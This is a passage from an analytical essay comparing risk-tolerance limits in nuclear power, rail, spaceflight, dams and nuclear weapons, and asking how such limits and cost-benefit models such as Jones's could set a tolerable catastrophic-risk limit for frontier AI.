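The comment period closed on 31 August 2026, and the rule could take effect early in 2027. The Energy Department, which oversees some reactors, has already dropped ALARA. The NRC has finished other parts of the overhaul. In October it let companies reuse data from military and Energy Department reactor projects in their licence applications, which some commenters feared would weaken independent review. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE,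 DOD*, the NRC said safety standards would not change, though one of its commissioners had told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced staff. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC published new rules in November to speed up licensing hearings.

Both governments have loosened strict rules without tightening lax ones elsewhere. They expect the benefit to come from more electricity, partly for AI data centres. That may be a good reason for reform, but it is not the trade in which one life is lost to save a hundred.

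### A cost-benefit tolerance for AI

A strict limit on AI risk could delay economic growth and medical progress. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighed these benefits against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, a society decides how many years to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises average consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. When the society stops, the risk disappears and consumption stays where it is.

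Using AI for a little longer is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones sets v at 6 for today, which fits a value of a statistical life of about $10 million. Since 10% is more than 6 × 1%, the society begins. As people grow richer, another dollar matters less to them and survival matters more, so v rises, and the society stops when v reaches 10.

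How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their welfare whether they are rich or poor. In that case, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of the rise in consumption, and reaches 10 after 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e⁻⁰·⁴, or 67%. Higher values of γ make the society much more cautious.

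| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

Even in the most cautious row, the society accepts a total risk 24,000 times greater than one in a million. The 1% yearly risk is an assumption, but the same rule gives a break-even level. With 10% growth and v at 6, the society would begin using AI at any yearly risk below about 1.7%, or 17,000 times one in a million. A one-in-a-million risk would be worth taking for a permanent 0.0006% rise in consumption, which is about 24 cents a year for someone who spends $40,000.

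Jones also considers AI that lengthens lives, which makes larger risks acceptable because the potential gain and loss are both years of life. In the extreme case, someone who cared only about their own expected lifespan would accept almost a 50% chance of immediate death in return for doubling the years they had left.

These results depend heavily on what would happen without AI. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, it would match the 57% gain in the γ = 2 row after about 23 years, so 4.5 years of AI would put it only about 18 years ahead. On Jones's welfare assumptions, that head start is worth about two extra years of life for a population of constant size. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, and all those years count equally, the head start justifies a total extinction risk of only about two in a million. This calculation extends the model and is not one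 of Jones's results, and economists who discount the distant future would accept far more risk. But it shows that cost-benefit analysis can support a limit close to the nuclear figures or one thousands of times looser, depending on how much weight it gives future people.

The break-even risk also applies only to a choice between AI as it is and no AI. If developers can make AI safer, the economists' common value justifies large spending on safety. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people prevents 8,000 expected deaths. At $1 million per life, a tenth of the American value, a regulator should require developers to spend up to $8 billion on that reduction, even if the risk were already far below Jones's break-even level.

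## The case that limits differ for good reasons

Some people think much of the disparity between safety regimes is justified, although advocates of strict limits and economists both treat it as something to correct. Two activities can carry the same chance of death and still differ in who chose the risk, who gains from it and how many people one accident would kill. A regulator that allows astronauts more risk than people who live near the launch site may be showing good judgement rather than inconsistency.

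### Consent

In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much consent matters. He estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities people choose, such as hunting and skiing, and for hazards they can't easily avoid, such as those from electricity supply. He then compared each risk with the estimated monetary value of the benefits. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk when they choose the risk themselves.

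American spaceflight has a gap of about that size. NASA's one-in-270 limit for crews is about 3,700 times the one-in-a-million limit that launch rules set for the member of the public most at risk, although NASA's figure covers a whole mission and the public one covers a single launch. British workplace rules give consent much less weight, with only a tenfold difference between the limits for workers and the public. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for the public, according to the philosopher Jonathan Wolff in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*

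Later researchers doubted Starr's figure. Otway and Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on the assumptions used. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate thirty activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. People also tend to understand and control the activities they choose, so the effect Starr attributed to consent may have come partly from understanding and control.

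Consent is still a good reason for a looser limit, but how much looser should depend on how well people understand the danger and how freely they could refuse it. An astronaut has years of training and could find other work, while a factory worker may have few other jobs to choose from. That difference might justify a looser limit for astronauts, but it doesn't show that either 3,700 or 10 is the right number.

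### Benefit to the people at risk

People can benefit from an activity that puts them at risk, even if they never chose the risk. *At Risk with No Benefit* (Waisman, 2025) compares two groups of Americans who face small risks from industry. Customers of a water company have about a one in 100,000 risk of dying from traces of arsenic, but they get clean drinking water in return. Subsistence fishers downstream of a power plant may die of heart disease because the plant's wastewater puts lead in the fish they eat. They might not buy the plant's electricity, work there or own its shares.

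Standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't consider whether the people at risk from an activity also benefit from it. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, a $12 million rule that would save one life fails either way. Waisman, a law professor, objects that this can sacrifice one group's interests to another's. He wants regulators to ask whether the people at risk benefit from the activity, and whether they would pay any of the cost of making it safer. As far as he can tell, the US Environmental Protection Agency doesn't systematically ask either question.

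Waisman does not rule out imposing some risk on the fishers, because he treats mutual benefit as a justification separate from consent. Drivers endanger one another under an unspoken agreement, and they all gain mobility. A fisher has no matching right to endanger the power company, but may still gain overall from electricity generation. In Waisman's example, electricity is worth $5,000 a year to a fisher who would pay $1,000 a year to avoid the one-in-10,000 risk that comes with it, so the fisher is $4,000 a year better off in a society that has power plants.

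The fisher's use of electric light justifies only the risk that power plants cannot avoid. It would not excuse a plant that could cheaply filter out the lead but didn't.

Large benefits to other people can sometimes justify a risk too. Waisman imagines a vaccine factory that exposes 100,000 people nearby to a one-in-100,000 chance of death, so that one of them will probably die, but saves 1,000 other people from a disease. He thinks this is at least arguably permissible, even if the people exposed to the risk gain nothing.

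### Control, dread and large accidents

Slovic and his colleagues found that people are especially concerned about hazards they dread, such as cancer, and hazards they cannot control. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006), Wolff contrasts car drivers, who have some control over what happens on the road, with air passengers, who rely completely on others. HSE accounts for dread by valuing the prevention of a cancer death at twice the usual amount, reasoning that people will pay extra to avoid that kind of death.

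Fear is unpleasant in itself, so a measure that calms millions of people does some good even if it saves few lives. Governments should arguably correct mistaken fears instead of paying to soothe them, but Wolff doubts that they can, because information campaigns are expensive, rarely have more than a marginal effect and come from sources that people distrust. He reluctantly suggests that almost useless safety devices may sometimes be the cheapest way to reduce anxiety. Reducing anxiety could justify some spending, but it is a poor reason for a risk limit, which should protect people as well as reassure them.

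A better reason to be stricter about accidents that kill many people at once is that they can do damage that the same number of deaths spread over many years would not. Wolff imagines a nuclear accident that happens once in 100,000 years and kills 100,000 people. On average it kills one person a year, the same as a hazard that kills one person every year. But a country can absorb one death a year indefinitely, whereas an accident that kills 100,000 could destroy a city's hospitals, employers and families in a day. Societal limits like the Dutch ones reflect this difference, because the frequency they allow falls faster than the death toll rises.

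### British trains and roads

British transport is a good test of these reasons because the same people use trains and roads, yet the railways have spent much more to save each life. When Wolff wrote, about six passengers died in British train accidents each year, while about 3,500 people died on the roads, some 2,000 of them in cars. Respondents to a survey of about 1,000 people guessed, on average, that 99 railway passengers died each year.

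The official British value of preventing a death was then a little over £1 million. Wolff gives the costs of two systems meant to stop trains from running into each other after passing a red signal:

- The railways had installed a partial system for about £585 million, or between £5 million and £20 million per life saved.
- Full automatic train protection (ATP), which would in theory make it impossible to pass a red signal, would cost at least £3.6 billion, or close to £100 million per passenger life saved.

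By some indications, he says, the money already spent could have saved perhaps ten times as many people on the roads.

The argument over automatic train protection (ATP) began with a crash at Clapham Junction, in London, in 1988. ATP would not have prevented that crash, because a wrongly installed signal had shown green. But two more crashes during the public inquiry killed seven people, and ATP prevents crashes of that kind. Anthony Hidden, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended installing ATP and put the cost at £140 million, according to StrategicRISK, a trade publication. By 1994 British Rail estimated that ATP would cost £759 million over twenty years for the whole network, according to Hansard (1996), the official report of Parliament.

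In March 1995 the government decided against installing automatic train protection (ATP) across the rail network. The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that the accidents ATP would prevent caused about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). His safety advisers thought other measures would probably save more lives for the money. ATP stayed on two pilot routes, and the advisers wanted it as standard on new high-speed lines. Engineers looked for cheaper substitutes, including a reminder device for drivers that might provide up to a quarter of ATP's benefit.

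Two later crashes are only weak evidence that the government's calculation was wrong, although they made the decision look like a serious mistake. Law and Mol list seven deaths at Southall in 1997 and 31 at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, both after trains passed red signals. If ATP had prevented only those two crashes, £759 million would have saved 38 lives at £20 million each. Counting each of the 564 injuries as a tenth of a death lowers the cost to about £8 million, which is still far above the official value. The crashes did change what the railways were willing to do, and Southall provided the incentive to bring the pilot system into full operation, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*.

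Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, reports that Britain, the European Union and the United States all formally value lives the same on the railways as on the roads. He finds that, in practice, strong legal, institutional and political pressures often push railways towards measures whose safety benefits are well below their cost. Wolff mentions, however, that the British industry used a higher value for accidents that kill several people. But any good justification for the whole gap between rail and road would have to come from outside official policy.

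Wolff calls the case against spending on rail safety the "irrationality argument", and points out that it assumes the only purpose of safety policy is to reduce deaths. People also care about what causes those deaths. He describes two equally likely and deadly derailments. In one, the railway has neglected its track, and in the other, a car bursts a tyre and skids through a fence into the path of a train. The public will blame the railway much more for the first, and may want it to spend more on preventing that kind of accident.

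Responsibility can also justify spending more to protect some people than others. Wolff argues that a railway owes more protection to its passengers and staff than to adult trespassers, who share responsibility for the danger they are in. It can spend more to reduce the risk to passengers without implying that trespassers' lives are worth less. He thinks the objection to such differences comes partly from the misleading phrase "value of preventing a fatality", which sounds like a price on a person.

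Wolff does not say whether the gap between rail and road was defensible, because he wants to describe people's concerns before deciding which should count. The strongest defence seems to be responsibility. Passengers depend entirely on the railway, and Evans notes that it is almost always wholly responsible for train collisions and derailments, while drivers share the blame for many road deaths. That might justify spending several times as much per life saved on rail, but it is hard to see how it could justify spending a hundred times as much. Many people who die on the roads, such as children in the back seat, are no more to blame than rail passengers.

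The other defences are weaker. The public's fear rested partly on a belief that trains killed about sixteen times as many passengers as they did. Wolff says companies and regulators overspend because nobody wants an accident in their own area, but that doesn't give passengers a reason to want the spending. Someone who commutes by train and drives at weekends would probably be safer if some of the money went to the roads.

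### A limit derived from aviation

The shipping regulators who borrowed aviation's ratio of deaths to revenue were trying to account for benefits in the limit. Multiplying that ratio by the revenue of a type of ship gives the number of deaths a year that such a ship may cause.

In an invented example, airlines cause one death for every $10 billion of revenue. A ship that earns $20 million a year may then cause 0.002 deaths a year. Regulators can turn that allowance into an F-N line of the form F = k/N. If the largest possible accident kills 1,000 people, expected deaths are

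k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7.5k a year

Setting this equal to 0.002 gives a k of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. Each ship may therefore have an accident that kills 100 or more people 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, or about once in 370,000 years.

Koessler and colleagues doubt that a risk limit proportional to company revenue suits AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. The limit would then be too strict. It could also be too lenient, because a developer that doubled its revenue would be allowed twice the risk, even if it had only raised its prices. Most people who die in airline crashes bought a ticket or worked on the plane, so the aviation ratio describes a risk that falls mainly on people who chose to fly and benefited from it. Applying that ratio to AI would extend the same tolerance to risks borne by people who had bought nothing from the developer.

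### Matching AI to its precedents

If these features justify different limits for existing hazards, they should also help set the limit for AI. The table compares frontier AI with cases on either side of each feature.

| Feature | Case for a looser limit | Case for a stricter limit | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Astronauts | People near a launch site | Closer to people near a launch site |
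| Benefit to those at risk | Customers of a water company | Fishers downstream of a power plant | Between the two |
| Control | Car drivers | Air passengers | Closer to air passengers |
| Deaths in one event | Road accidents | A severe nuclear accident | As bad as a nuclear accident, or worse |

People outside the AI companies have not agreed to the risk. Someone who uses a chatbot may accept the chance of a bad answer, but cannot accept the risk of a catastrophe on behalf of strangers. Voters in a developer's home country have some say through their government, while people elsewhere have almost none. A person who distrusts a nearby reactor can at least move, but Koessler and colleagues point out that harm from AI may occur anywhere in the world. The people at risk also cannot do much to protect themselves, since other people decide how to train a model and when to release it.

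AI misuse also resembles murder and terrorism. Wolff doubts that government spending on deterring murderers and preventing terrorist attacks would be justified at £1 million per life saved. Part of the reason for this spending may be that malicious people make the future harder to predict, so a regulator can't rely on past accident rates. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would raise concerns about both malice and unpredictability.

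The resemblance supports a strict limit for AI even if no existing limit is a mistake. Someone can believe that NASA is right to accept a one-in-270 risk for volunteers, and that road limits suit road accidents, and still conclude that AI belongs with the hazards that regulators control most tightly. This conclusion doesn't depend on the weakest premise in the case for levelling up, that lax limits result from delay, pressure or ignorance.

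However, copying the rule for the most similar group would not be enough, because AI would also need a limit on societal risk. Wolff notes that under Britain's one-in-a-million level for broadly acceptable risk, a hazard affecting everyone in the country could kill about 50 people a year without requiring any further spending on safety. If a hazard affected all eight billion people in the world, the same rule would allow 8,000 deaths a year.

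The possible benefits of AI are the main reason to allow more risk. New medicines or cheaper goods could reach people who never deal with an AI company, so an ordinary person may have more to gain from AI than Waisman's fishers have from one power plant. But like the fishers, that person might gain from the industry as a whole without gaining from the riskiest model.

The vaccine example gives a rough idea of how much risk such benefits might justify. If AI prevented a million deaths a year, and society accepted one expected death for every 1,000 lives saved, it would accept 1,000 expected deaths a year. A yearly chance of about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ of killing everyone alive would produce the same number of expected deaths, and is close to the strictest nuclear goals for large releases. The match is a coincidence, since the million is an invented figure and Waisman does not present his ratio as the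 highest justifiable one. A benefit ten times as large would allow ten times the risk. The estimate also excludes future generations, which can outweigh everything else in cost-benefit estimates for AI.

Waisman's condition that the risk must be unavoidable makes the benefits less decisive. If developers could produce the same medicines two years later with a much safer model, the riskier model's advantage would be that patients would get them two years earlier. That could still save many lives, but a developer who cites the whole benefit of AI to justify one risky release would be counting benefits that a safer release could also provide.

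### Choosing features to fit the answer

A critic can object that this method lets people reach whatever answer they want. Someone can emphasise consent and catastrophe to justify a strict limit, or benefits to justify a loose one. Four yes-or-no features produce 16 combinations, enough to rationalise a separate limit for each regime in the earlier table.

Wolff's discussion of asteroids shows how easy it is to find reasons after the fact for treating risks differently. A British task force put the yearly chance of a collision that would kill 1.5 billion people at one in 250,000, which averages 6,000 deaths a year. At $2 million per life, that would justify spending $12 billion a year on prevention. In the early 2000s the United States spent $3.9 million a year on tracking large objects in space. Perhaps officials doubted the probability, or thought that future generations could protect themselves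 more cheaply. Wolff suspects that people would be much less relaxed about a new kind of power station with the same chance of killing as many people. He suggests that this is because a power station is optional and its profits can pay for safety. These distinctions are sensible, but he concedes that any behaviour could have innumerable explanations.

The best protection against this problem is to choose the features, and decide roughly how much each one matters, before considering the hazard in dispute. Each feature should have a moral justification that does not depend on existing limits. Consent does, because people generally think it matters whether someone agreed to a danger. Users of the method must also accept inconvenient results. Anyone who cites lack of consent to argue for a strict AI limit must also count AI's benefits, and anyone who cites the benefits must ask who would receive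 them.

Regulators' own rules also give a sense of how much weight they assign to such features when they have to state it openly. HSE allows workers ten times the risk that it allows the public, and it values preventing a cancer death at twice the usual amount. These two figures measure different things, and other regulators might choose larger ones, but both are small compared with the gaps of thousands of times that people sometimes use these features to explain.

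The features also cannot explain much of the difference between countries' limits for the same hazard. People living near reactors in France and the United States have similar levels of consent and control and get similar benefits from the electricity, but the French goal for large releases is a hundred times stricter than the American goal for operating plants. Different definitions of a large release may account for part of that gap. Any remainder would need another explanation, possibly a mistake by one of the regulators.

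## How to tell whether the lax limits or the strict ones are wrong

If a mistake explains part of the gap between the French and American goals for large releases, the gap alone does not show which regulator made it. The American goal could be too loose, the French goal could be too strict, or the right level could lie between them. The goals could also be both too loose or both too strict.

Anyone who draws a conclusion from a conflict between lax and strict limits therefore has to add an assumption about which way to correct them. People who want AI held to the strictest limit assume that delay, industry pressure or ignorance explains the lax ones. Economists assume that society should pay about the same to save a life everywhere. Choosing a limit midway between the two also requires an assumption, that regulators are equally likely to err in either direction.

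Khlaaf and Myers West decide whether the lax or the strict limit is wrong by looking at who set each one, since they trust public deliberation more than technologists with an interest in deploying AI. But that reasoning can't settle a conflict between two public regulators, because neither has a financial interest in selling reactors.

### How courts choose between extending and withdrawing

American courts face a similar choice when a law treats two groups unequally without a good reason. Judges can make the groups equal by giving both the better treatment or both the worse. Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, qualified for $153.30 a month in Social Security benefits as a husband, but the government cancelled the whole sum because he had a $573 pension. A woman in his position would have kept the money under a temporary exception. Congress had provided that if a court struck down the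 exception, nobody new should benefit from it, so Mathews could win his case and still receive nothing.

In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Mathews could sue over a benefit given to women but not to men, even if winning would only end the benefit for women. He had a right to equal treatment, not to a particular sum, so either extending the benefit to men or withdrawing it from women would satisfy that right. The justices said that courts should ordinarily extend a benefit, but should consider how committed the legislature was to its main rule and how much an extension would disrupt the rest of the law. They did not have to choose a remedy in this case. They upheld the unequal treatment because it protected people who had planned their retirement around the old rules.

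In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court did have to choose between a lax rule and a strict one. An unmarried American mother could pass citizenship to a child born abroad if she had lived in the United States for one year, while an unmarried father needed a longer period, now five years. The Court found this difference unconstitutional and applied the longer requirement to unmarried mothers from then on. Congress had treated residence as evidence of attachment to the country, and the longer requirement already covered most children with one foreign parent. Extending the one-year rule to unmarried fathers would also have left married parents with a stricter rule than unmarried ones, which Congress could hardly have intended.

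Other lawyers accepted the finding of discrimination and wanted the opposite remedy. Take Care's *Morales-Santana and the Mean Remedy* complained that the decision made the children of American mothers worse off and did nothing for Morales-Santana, whose father had missed the residence requirement by a few days. Tracy Thomas rewrote the opinion so that it kept most of the original reasoning but extended the easier rule, a result that *Commentary on Sessions v. Morales-Santana* considers more just. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, once abandoned an article on the choice partly because the problem was too hard. (Lawyers call the Court's remedy "leveling down" because it reduces a benefit, although it applies the stricter rule to everyone.)

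A safety regulator who borrowed the Court's test would look for the main rule and the least disruptive change. Both would probably count against applying the strictest limit everywhere. Many regulators have settled on an individual risk of 10⁻⁶ a year, so a much stricter limit looks like the exception, and extending it to every dam and railway would disrupt far more than loosening it in one industry. However, the test is meant for finding what a legislature would have wanted, which may not be safe. Too many dams could still fail under a rule that covers most of them. The test is even less useful for AI, because legislatures have not yet adopted a main rule on how often AI may cause a disaster.

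The Levelling Down Objection in moral philosophy counts fully against loosening a strict safety limit only if loosening it helps nobody. The objection is to the view that inequality is bad in itself, which implies that in a world where some people see well and others are partly blind, it would be in one way better if everyone went completely blind. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, thought the objection had considerable force but was not decisive, and Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that it can be resisted. Loosening a nuclear limit to match a dam limit may seem similar, since people near reactors lose protection and people near dams gain none. But a looser limit might bring cheaper electricity, less coal smoke or money for other safety measures. Whether those benefits justify the extra risk depends on how large they are,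 and the objection is no help in measuring them.

### Choosing the lowest of many limits

A regulator who picks the lowest of many uncertain limits will often pick one that is too low, just as the lowest bidder for a building contract is often the one who most underestimated the cost. An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Ten regulators try to set the same correct limit, and their errors are independent and equally likely to make a limit too strict or too lax. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two-thirds of the limits are within a factor of ten of the correct one.

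On average, the strictest of the ten limits is 1.54 orders of magnitude below the correct one:

10¹·⁵⁴ ≈ 35

The strictest limit is therefore typically about 35 times too strict. It could be too lax only if all ten regulators set their limits too lax, which has a one in 1,024 chance. The error grows as more regulators are compared. The strictest limit would be about 4 times too strict with two regulators and about 110 times too strict with thirty.

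A shared bias can reverse this conclusion. If industry pressure had loosened all ten limits by a factor of about 32, the average limit would be too lax by that factor and the strictest would be about right. Advocates of strictness can accept the statistics and argue that real limits have been loosened in this way.

Real regulators fit neither version exactly. The hazards they regulate may deserve different limits, and regulators copy one another, so their errors are not independent. Copying brings the strictest limit closer to the rest, but it also spreads any mistake in the limit being copied. The size of the errors in the example is plausible, since the six national figures for large releases in the earlier table have a standard deviation of about 0.9 orders of magnitude. Some of that spread comes from different definitions of a large release.

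Comparing limits cannot reveal a bias they all share. If every limit were 30 times too lax, the gaps between them would be the same as if they were right on average. A regulator needs other evidence to tell whether the strictest limit is a mistake, or else a reason to be strict without knowing.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

One such reason is that the two possible mistakes may not be equally costly. Choosing the strict limit has the lower expected loss if

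p × L > (1 − p) × S

Even if there is only a 10% chance that the lax limit is the mistaken one, the strict limit is the better choice whenever the loss from keeping a mistaken lax limit is more than nine times the loss from imposing the strict limit when the lax one was right.

Irreversible harm can make L very large. Behrens and Özcan list the potential for "poorly predictable, irreversible, large-scale harm to the public" as one of the two characteristics of advanced AI that should determine how regulators assess it. Nobody can correct a lax limit after human extinction, so even someone who thinks the strict limit is probably too strict may have good reason to adopt it.

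The usual reply is that delay also costs lives, and that a patient who dies waiting for a medicine is lost for good. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year. Under a lax limit, developers would run a yearly risk of 10⁻⁴ of killing all eight billion people, which amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. A strict limit of 10⁻⁷ would remove nearly all of that risk but would keep the technology off the market. If only people alive today count, each year of delay costs slightly more lives than it saves. Strictness breaks even when the yearly risk it removes equals the lives lost to delay each year divided by the lives at stake:

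10⁶ / (8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁻⁴

That result assumes the danger returns as soon as the delay ends. If developers used a two-year delay to make the technology permanently safer, the delay would lead to two million deaths, but the lower risk would save about 16 million lives over the following twenty years. Counting future generations changes the result even more. With Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives, the break-even risk falls to 10⁻¹¹ a year, and even the strictest nuclear goal would be far too lax.

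Regulators may be slow to undo a mistake, as the history of the NRC's large-release guideline suggests. A mistaken AI limit that lasted forty years instead of five would do roughly eight times as much damage. A strict limit may also fail to reduce the risk if developers elsewhere don't follow it. The choice depends on how many lives AI would save each year, how much risk the limit would remove, how long the delay and the added safety would each last, and how much weight we give to future people.

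How strict the limit should be also depends on whether setting it too lax does more damage than setting it too strict. Suppose the loss grows in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude by which a limit misses the correct level, and is nine times as large when the limit is too lax as when it is too strict by the same amount. The regulator should then choose a limit with only a 10% chance of being too lax. With the ten unbiased regulators in the example, that limit is about 2.5 times stricter than the geometric mean of their limits. The lowest of the ten limits is typically about 35 times stricter than that mean, and choosing it would make sense only if a limit that was too lax caused nearly two million times the loss of one that was equally too strict.

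Uncertainty about a shared bias changes this result greatly. If all ten regulators could share an error in either direction, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a nine-to-one difference in costs would justify a limit about 22 times stricter than their average, and a difference of about thirteen to one would justify one 35 times stricter. The case for the strictest limit therefore depends heavily on how wrong regulators might be as a group. What happened after they set their limits provides some evidence on this.

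### What accidents reveal

Regulators of common harms can check their limits against experience. Behrens and Özcan, for example, date modern data collection on outbreaks of foodborne illness to the 1970s. Nuclear regulators have far fewer accidents to learn from. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, with three well-known accidents that severely damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down after the same tsunami.

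If every reactor had met the American objective of 10⁻⁴, the expected number of accidents would be two, with about a one-in-three chance of three or more, so the record is compatible with that objective. If every reactor had met the 10⁻⁵ limit used in France and Finland, the expected number would be 0.2, with about a one-in-900 chance of three or more.

The gap is wider for large releases. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released enough radioactivity to force mass evacuations. If all the world's reactors had met a goal of 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, the chance of two or more such accidents would be about two in a million. The record includes older designs and a Soviet reactor without a modern containment building, so it doesn't show that French reactors miss the goal today. Accident-free operation can't show that they meet it either, because establishing a rate below 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence would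 require about 30 million reactor-years without a large release. Running 400 reactors, that would take 75,000 years.

A bad accident record shows that reactors are more dangerous than a limit allows, not that the limit is too lax. Drivers who break a 30 mph limit don't prove that it should be 20. But the record does suggest that a strict limit may protect people much less than it appears to. If risk assessments routinely underestimate the chance of an accident by a factor of ten, a plant that appears to meet a limit of 10⁻⁵ actually has a risk of 10⁻⁴. A regulator could respond by requiring a lower estimate, but improving the estimates would address the problem more directly.

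Accident records can also suggest that a limit is too strict. The Three Mile Island accident destroyed much of the core but released little radioactivity, so core damage can be a poor guide to harm. In response to Fukushima, Germany gave up nuclear power, closing its last reactors in 2023, while Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some under tighter rules. Such different reactions to the same accident make it hard to infer how much risk people in general will tolerate.

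When a regulator tightens a limit after a disaster, as happened with American dams after the failures of the 1970s, the change may correct an old mistake or reflect alarm. Asking how surprising the disaster should have been helps show which. Suppose engineers think that each of 1,000 dams has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given year. They should expect a failure about once a decade, so a single failure gives them little reason to revise the estimate, however many people it kills. Three unrelated failures in one year would give them much more reason, because the chance of that would be about one in 6,500 if their estimate were right.

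A single disaster can still justify a stricter rule if it exposes a cause that analysts had missed. The Fukushima tsunami disabled several reactors at once, and an assessment that treated each reactor separately would have underestimated that danger. Otherwise, a disaster mainly makes people pay more attention to the risk. That attention may expose a limit that was always too lax, but it also tends to make limits stricter over time, since decades without a disaster rarely lead to public inquiries. Limits may therefore end up too strict in an industry that has had a famous disaster and stay too lax in one that has been lucky.

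### Nuclear war, a risk without a limit

The most important lax regime may be the one for nuclear weapons, which has no risk limit at all. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, or roughly 0.26% and 0.05% a year over about twenty years.

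The experts' and superforecasters' estimates are both far above any civil limit. The loosest societal limit compared earlier, the British one for communities near dangerous cargo, allows 10⁻⁸ a year when extended to accidents that kill ten million people. The experts' estimate is about 260,000 times higher, and the superforecasters' is 50,000 times higher.

Such forecasts can't be checked against a record of nuclear wars, and they vary with the question asked. When Williams and colleagues converted earlier surveys into yearly risks, the results ranged from about 0.05% to 2.2%. The highest came from a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, who gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but their forecast implied an 80% chance of that. The surveys also used different definitions, and a single attack could kill far fewer than ten million people. Still, the forecasts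 would have to be too high by a factor of tens of thousands for nuclear war to fall within the British line.

The American military once considered a limit for a related danger, accidental nuclear explosions. In 1957 a report from Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed that such accidents should cause no more expected deaths a year than natural disasters caused in the United States. Deliberate use was a much greater danger but had no such limit. An analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists later applied Sandia's criterion to full-scale nuclear war and got a maximum risk of about 0.0005% a year, or one war in 200,000 years. The analyst acknowledged that the criterion was open to question, and estimated that the real risk was at least 100 and possibly 1,000 times higher.

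Governments do consider the probability of nuclear war, but mostly one decision at a time, which is different from deciding how much risk to accept every year. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes how American officials in the Cuban Missile Crisis weighed each option partly by how likely it was to lead to nuclear war. It also quotes Antony Blinken, the former US secretary of state, on why even a rise from 5% to 15% in the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons was serious.

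Deterrence may prevent large conventional wars, and some of the less worried participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues emphasised how well it had worked. That could be why governments accept the present risk, but it would not explain why they neglect measures that leave deterrence intact. The median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 25%, yet gave it only a 15% chance of being built. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* reports that participants considered such a network the most promising option, ahead of more widely discussed proposals like a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

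The survey also asked what would happen if someone spent $500 million on getting the network adopted. The experts' median chance of success rose from 15% to 25%. Combining their median answers gives a rough estimate of the deaths this would prevent, counting only ten million deaths per catastrophe:

0.05 × 0.25 × 0.10 × 10,000,000 = 12,500

That is $40,000 per life saved. The superforecasters were more pessimistic about the network and less worried about war, and their answers imply about $420,000 per life. Multiplying medians from separate questions is crude, and campaigners may overestimate what money can achieve in diplomacy. But both figures are far below the $10 million that American regulators might spend to save a life elsewhere, so by the economists' own standard, governments are doing too little about this risk.

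Nuclear war is therefore a strong example of a lax regime that is wrong, and of a risk people live with although nobody chose its level. It is weaker evidence that other lax regimes are wrong. No national regulator can inspect a rival's arsenal or order it to shut down, so the risk can stay high even if every government would prefer it lower. A dam regulator can do both at the dams it oversees, so if it reviews the alternatives and keeps a looser limit, critics need evidence about dams to show that the decision was a mistake.

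## Converting a nuclear limit into a limit for AI

Even if a regulator accepts the strict nuclear goals for reactors, each step in converting them into a limit for AI requires an assumption that the goals do not contain. The NRC's guideline for new reactor designs, one large release per million reactor-years, is a convenient starting point. Starting from the French figure of 10⁻⁷ would make the converted limits ten times stricter.

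### From reactor-years to years of AI

The world has about 440 power reactors. If each of them just met the guideline, the yearly number of large releases worldwide would be

440 × 10⁻⁶ = 4.4 × 10⁻⁴

or one in roughly 2,300 years.

AI has no obvious equivalent of a reactor. A regulator could apply the one-in-a-million limit to all AI together or to each model, or it could allow the AI industry the same total risk as the world's reactors.

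| Allowance | Risk per year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million for all AI together | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% |
| One in a million for each of 50 models | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5% |
| The same total as 440 reactors | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3% |

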